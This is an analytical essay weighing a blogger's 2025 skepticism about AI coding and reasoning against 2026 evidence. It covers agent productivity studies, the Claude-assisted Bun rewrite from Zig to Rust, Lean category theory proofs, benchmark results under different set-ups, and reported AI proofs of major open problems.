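Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives a factor of 1.54 for files, and applying it five times gives 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51 and 1.10. If lines of code were unlimited, so that G was infinite, files would grow by a factor of 1.59 and releases again by 1.09. On this model, autocomplete had already achieved almost all the gains possible from faster typing. The agents increased releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later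 stages such as preparing changes for review. The economists call the model highly stylised.

The study was not an experiment, and people may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. To estimate this effect, the economists looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found that their commits rose by a lasting 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the 109%, but not most of it. The data cover only public projects and are of little use for judging quality. Of the three agents the study reports separately, only Claude Code came with a clear rise in releases, of 29%, while OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent came with almost none. This fits Diehl's preference for Claude, though more skilled developers may have chosen Claude Code.

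Some of the extra software ended up in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Diehl had predicted that models would take over the market for throwaway software "with alarming speed". These figures look very consistent with that prediction, although good new apps may also be struggling to get noticed.

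"Incremental" fits a 30% rise in releases better than an eightfold rise in lines of code. Even for releases, the word may be becoming outdated. All the developers in the study had adopted their tools by December 2025, and among early users of Claude Code the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

### Diehl's predictions a year later

Diehl thought fully autonomous software engineers were a long way off. METR tracks something close to this autonomy by estimating how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The blogger Dubach quotes estimates of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the 2025 trial, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, but a twelvefold increase is large even after allowing for that.

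The most impressive case from real work is Bun, a program for running JavaScript with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines and that a small team would have needed a full year for the job. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source, but the result is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that had not yet been released, as Sumner's account implied.

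Claude wrote the code, but Sumner did a good deal:

- He decided that a rewrite was worth trying, and that it should happen all at once and keep the old design.
- He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and read through the resulting guide.
- He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
- He had every change go to two further copies of Claude, which saw only the change and had instructions to find what was wrong with it.
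- He watched the output for most of the 11 days. When copies of Claude began to disrupt one another's unfinished work, he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible.

When something went wrong, Sumner changed the process that produced the code and left the code itself to Claude. Otherwise his method was the same as Diehl's, on a huge scale. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's accepts, and Bun already had a language-independent test suite with about a million checks. The copies of Claude that reviewed the work still found serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible.

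A rewrite is an unusually convenient task for a model, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Claude also did not decide that Bun was worth rewriting, and judging what is worth building is a large part of what Diehl means by an engineer. But "nowhere near" suggests a gap that would take many years to close, and within one year a single engineer was supervising work that used to take a team.

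Diehl also predicted that a model would not write secure modules for the Linux kernel "anytime soon". So far this looks right for unsupervised work. The agents in *SpecBench* attempted whole kernels, but hidden tests exposed the most failures in the most complex tasks, and the results from Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent working alone would probably leave security holes. These benchmarks do not test how well a model does when an expert asks for security and reviews the result.

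His prediction about designing niche languages outside the training data is harder to check. Bun shows that Claude could read a great deal of Zig, a fairly uncommon language, but Zig has public code to learn from and somebody else designed it.

Diehl expected that a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory would run the equivalent of 2025's best models "within a few years", probably thanks to a Chinese lab. Engineers commonly compress models to about four bits per parameter, so 64 gigabytes can hold at most 128 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. At the same compression, Llama 3.1 405B would need more than three times that much memory, so a laptop model would have to do much more with each parameter. Chinese labs are competitive. They made four of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested, and none of the six was more than nine points behind the leader in producing working, secure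 code. But those are the labs' flagship models, not laptop versions, and the few years Diehl allowed have not yet passed.

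## The Lean test of 2026, and how Diehl's estimate of progress changed

Diehl doubted the prospect of autonomous engineers and also believed that the models were running out of room to improve, which he argued in three essays in the summer of 2025. In February 2026 he wrote that models had become "exponentially better" at formal proof over the previous six months, which began around the time of the third essay.

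### The slowdown claim of 2025

In June, Diehl wrote that scaling seemed to be "hitting a wall of diminishing returns" and that, without a new architecture, the labs were paying more and more for smaller and smaller gains. In July, he listed an "inability to reason abstractly" among the models' faults and described their recent improvements as ones "you can barely notice". To him, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had been a revolution, but GPT-4's successors felt like minor revisions. In August, he placed the models "late on the S-curve of improvement through sheer scale". An S-curve climbs slowly, then steeply, then flattens.

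The June and August claims are about how much models improve when they are made larger. Both could be true even if models were improving quickly for another reason, such as better training methods or tools. The July claim is much broader, because it is that the models themselves had nearly stopped improving.

Diehl thought benchmarks measured almost nothing except themselves. But in his June essay he made an exception for tasks with binary answers, such as formal proof.

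Diehl may have revised these essays since. His blog index lists the June essay under a slightly different title, "What is AI market actually worth?", so he has probably changed at least the heading. The index also lists "AI Slopocalypse 2027", from May 2025, which is a parody and shouldn't count as a forecast.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written as code. Lean, the one Diehl used, is also a programming language. Its creator, de Moura (2026), stresses in *Lean* that a small trusted kernel checks the proofs and that other programs can check them independently.

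People rarely write out every step of a proof and instead use tactics, which are commands that make Lean look for the steps. The tactic `simp` simplifies an expression using equations Lean already has, and `rw` applies one chosen equation. If a tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the code.

The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited 161 tasks that require a program in Lean and a proof that it meets a specification, and judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. This risk was small in Diehl's test, because his definitions came from two standard textbooks and he had been working with them for ten years.

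### A monad is a monoid in the category of endofunctors

Category theory studies objects and the arrows between them, largely ignoring what the objects are made of. Diehl has a small library of its definitions and theorems, called Kitty Cats, which he rewrites whenever he wants to try a new language. He has written versions in Haskell, Agda, Idris and Coq. The library's main result is that a monad is a monoid in the category of endofunctors, a sentence that functional programmers repeat as a joke.

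A monoid has a way of combining two things into one, and a neutral element that changes nothing. The grouping must not matter when combining more than two things. Whole numbers with addition are a monoid, since the neutral element is zero and grouping doesn't affect the sum, so (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4).

An endofunctor turns each object of a category into another object of the same category, and does the same for the arrows. In programming, "list of" is an endofunctor, since it turns numbers into lists of numbers. Applying it twice gives lists of lists. A monad is an endofunctor with two further operations. For lists, one operation wraps an item in a list of its own, and the other flattens a list of lists. With three layers, it must not matter which two layers the program flattens first:

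```
Outer layers first: [[[1,2],[3]],[[4]]] → [[1,2],[3],[4]] → [1,2,3,4]
Inner layers first: [[[1,2],[3]],[[4]]] → [[1,2,3],[4]]   → [1,2,3,4]
```

Flattening therefore combines two uses of "list of" into one, as addition combines two numbers, and wrapping corresponds to zero. The rules for a monad are the rules for a monoid, applied to endofunctors.

A mathematician could stop there, but a Lean proof requires more bookkeeping. The monad rules are equations about one object at a time, and the proof has to convert them into equations about operations on the whole category, which is the form the monoid rules take. It also relies on an earlier proof that endofunctors combine properly, including that the two ways of regrouping four of them agree.

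### Two half-hour sessions with Claude

Diehl reports in *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?* that in February 2026 he and Claude Opus 4.6 built the whole library, about 900 lines of Lean, in two 30-minute sessions. Claude could use Lean's language server through MCP to see what remained to be proved at any line, read the errors and try several tactics to find one that made progress.

Claude wrote the basic definitions easily, though Diehl thought most competent models could have done the same. It also proved the Yoneda lemma, a central theorem of category theory, including a step that Diehl considered tricky. For the monad proof, it found the right structure but filled the middle of the definition with long nested expressions, which were correct but which Diehl thought would terrify a new reader. With Claude's help, he moved the repeated conversion step into a small helper, which cut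 the definition from 22 lines to 7. Some of the work had only moved elsewhere, so the gain was mainly in readability. Diehl thinks people are still "decisively better" at knowing what a reader needs to see.

The other limit was planning. Claude could finish a proof that needed one tactic or a short chain of them. It needed help when it had to introduce an equation, simplify it in a particular way and then apply it at the right place in a long expression. Diehl compared its mistakes to those of a graduate student in their first semester of using a proof assistant.

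This is better evidence than Diehl's ranking of coding assistants, because Lean's kernel checked the finished proofs and nobody can dispute that they are correct. It is less clear how much of the result is due to Claude. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* divides formalising a theory into choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking up the theorems, proving the pieces and finding out why Lean rejects a proof. The textbooks and Diehl's earlier versions had settled the concepts, and Diehl helped to break up the proofs. He didn't count his interventions or time himself without the model. He also knew from four earlier versions where the proofs get difficult, which another user would not.

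Claude probably knew the material too, from similar proofs in its training data. Lean's main public library, Mathlib, covers much of the same category theory, although Diehl's project imported nothing from it. The test is therefore weak evidence against another of Diehl's complaints from July 2025, that models are brittle outside their training data.

His account of earlier attempts is harder to reconcile with the 2025 essays. Diehl says he ran this exercise periodically, and that models could barely write valid Lean a year earlier, while six months earlier they could do simple proofs but failed on Lean's more abstract features. By his dates, the models progressed to simple proofs between February and August 2025, when he was calling their improvements barely noticeable. Perhaps he was thinking of everyday programming when he wrote the essays. He also says the connection to the language server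 did not exist six months earlier, so his comparison can't separate the effects of better models and better tools.

### The same model at 8% and at 59%

*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks models to prove 100 category theory theorems in Lean, seems at first to contradict Diehl. Claude Opus 4.5, the version before the one Diehl used, did best, but it solved only 8.25% in one attempt and 12% in four.

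In those runs the model received a formal statement and had to write the complete proof without searching the library or seeing Lean's errors. Diehl's Claude could correct itself after each error and had an expert's help. Rongge (2026) announced the benchmark in a forum thread, *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*, where Jason Rute called these baselines very weak. He suggested testing Claude Code with Lean's tools, since that was what people used. Some LeanCat problems are also much harder than anything in Kitty Cats. One of the benchmark's creators said in the thread that some individual proofs took more than 1,000 lines, which is longer than Diehl's whole library.

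Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, later put Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop. The model proposes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again with the errors and its own notes on what has failed. All four of these results are for the same model:

| Set-up | LeanCat problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.25% |
| Four separate attempts | 12% |
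| Up to four rounds with library search and Lean's errors | 21% |
| Up to 50 rounds with search, errors and notes | 59% |

The model kept notes only in the last set-up, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a low score in the first row is very weak evidence of what the model can do with tools. The best result in the conference version of the benchmark by Xu and colleagues is still 24%, which a different model achieved in a short loop of the same kind.

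Opus 4.5 solved 55% of the easy problems in four attempts and none of the hard ones, a difference that Xu and colleagues emphasize as an "abstraction gap". Part of that gap comes from how they defined "hard", because half of each problem's difficulty rating depended on how many of the tested models had solved it.

### Feedback or longer thinking

Diehl tried giving Claude more time to reason and saw no obvious improvement. It would take longer and then use the same `simp` tactic. He suspected that feedback from the language server mattered more, though he warned that he had not measured this carefully.

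Requena and colleagues did measure it, on 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Feedback from Lean brought the largest gain, notes on earlier attempts the second largest, and search tools a smaller one. That agrees with Diehl, but longer thinking helped too. Raising Opus 4.5's thinking limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the same increase. Diehl may have missed the effect because he helped whenever Claude got stuck, which left less room for extra thinking to improve the results.

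The choice of model still mattered when the models had tools. With 20 attempts and no feedback, every model solved around 5% of the problems. In the loop, the Claude models solved about three times as many as Google's Gemini models, which kept trying to load outdated or nonexistent parts of Mathlib. So some of the improvement Diehl noticed was probably in the models, even if it appeared only when they had tools.

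*CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of textbook problems in applied mathematics, supports his point about planning. Agents did better than models without tools but left many problems unsolved, and breaking long proofs into parts was one of the main obstacles. Results were better in program verification, where an audit by Sosso and colleagues found that, on tasks with sound specifications, agents wrote a specification, a program and an accepted proof up to 96.2% of the time. One of the three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

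### New theorems in 2026

Diehl tested Claude on theorems that mathematicians had proved long ago. In the same month, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions with their models. The questions were chosen because their answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

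By autumn AI models were settling famous problems. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026), which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700. In November Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and the Lean version ran to 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), about 19,000 times the length of Diehl's library.

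A proof of VP ≠ VNP followed three days later. The problem concerns how hard it is to compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the determinant from linear algebra is *ad* − *bc*. For larger grids, both use one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can do this for the permanent.

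Anthropic's paper proves that any such method needs at least about

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large grids, where *c* is a positive constant. A fixed power *n*^k equals 2^(k · log n), with the logarithm in base 2. However large *k* is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually grows past any fixed multiple of log n, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both came with Lean versions, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers a higher standard than journals normally ask for. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far. He also thinks the more famous question of P versus NP remains far out of reach for people and machines, while Aaronson would not rule out a proof within weeks.

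It is not believable that systems that do this have an "inability to reason abstractly", and it is also hard to call them mimics. One of the 372 problems was the unique games conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving it, found that OpenAI's proof relied on a bizarre construction that was new to her (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Moshkovitz also found the paper "so horribly written" that she needed AI to read it, which supports Diehl's remark about readability. But Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), so part of the problem may be that nobody had asked for a readable proof. It matters whether people can read such proofs because, as de Moura argues in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, they still have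 to understand the definitions and statements to guide the work and build on it.

### Who else expected too little

Like Diehl, Fortnow underestimated AI's progress. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that within five years AI would also find the proofs. Even in his hopeful post of February 2026, Diehl expected AI to take over the tedious parts of formalisation and leave people to find the connections between structures.

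In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, the month of Diehl's S-curve remark, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, and by September 2026 the score was 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee anything like this. He did so in July 2025, when Diehl was comparing chief executives to high priests. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

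Todd had argued in early 2025 that AI was advancing fast, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion, but he counts his own misses and his numbers are easy to check. One of his explanations may apply to Diehl. Todd had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who needs a finished proof would see a model fail nearly every time at either of the lower scores, and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

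Diehl's narrower claim, that returns from sheer size were falling, is harder to judge. Todd credits progress to training on more data and computation, to reinforcement learning, to longer thinking and to software that lets models act as agents, and he says all four have kept working. If the last three produced most of the progress, Diehl could still be right about size, but the labs don't publish enough about their best models for an outsider to find out. The results do rule out the conclusion he drew from the claim in July, that users should expect little more from the models.

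The Lean results are weaker evidence about ordinary work, partly because mathematics done in a proof assistant is about as easy to check as any work. Most of the office work that Diehl called beyond the models in June 2025 has no equivalent of the proof assistant's kernel, which rejects incorrect proofs, and neither does deciding what software to build. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative, but they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

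In his February post, Diehl doesn't withdraw the 2025 essays or mention scaling. He puts "reasoning" in quotation marks and leaves it to philosophers to decide whether the models only approximate it. He explicitly changes his mind only about formal proof, where he had run the same exercise several times and the answer was either right or wrong. As of August 2026, his blog index listed no later post about AI, and there is no known comment by him on the autumn's proofs.
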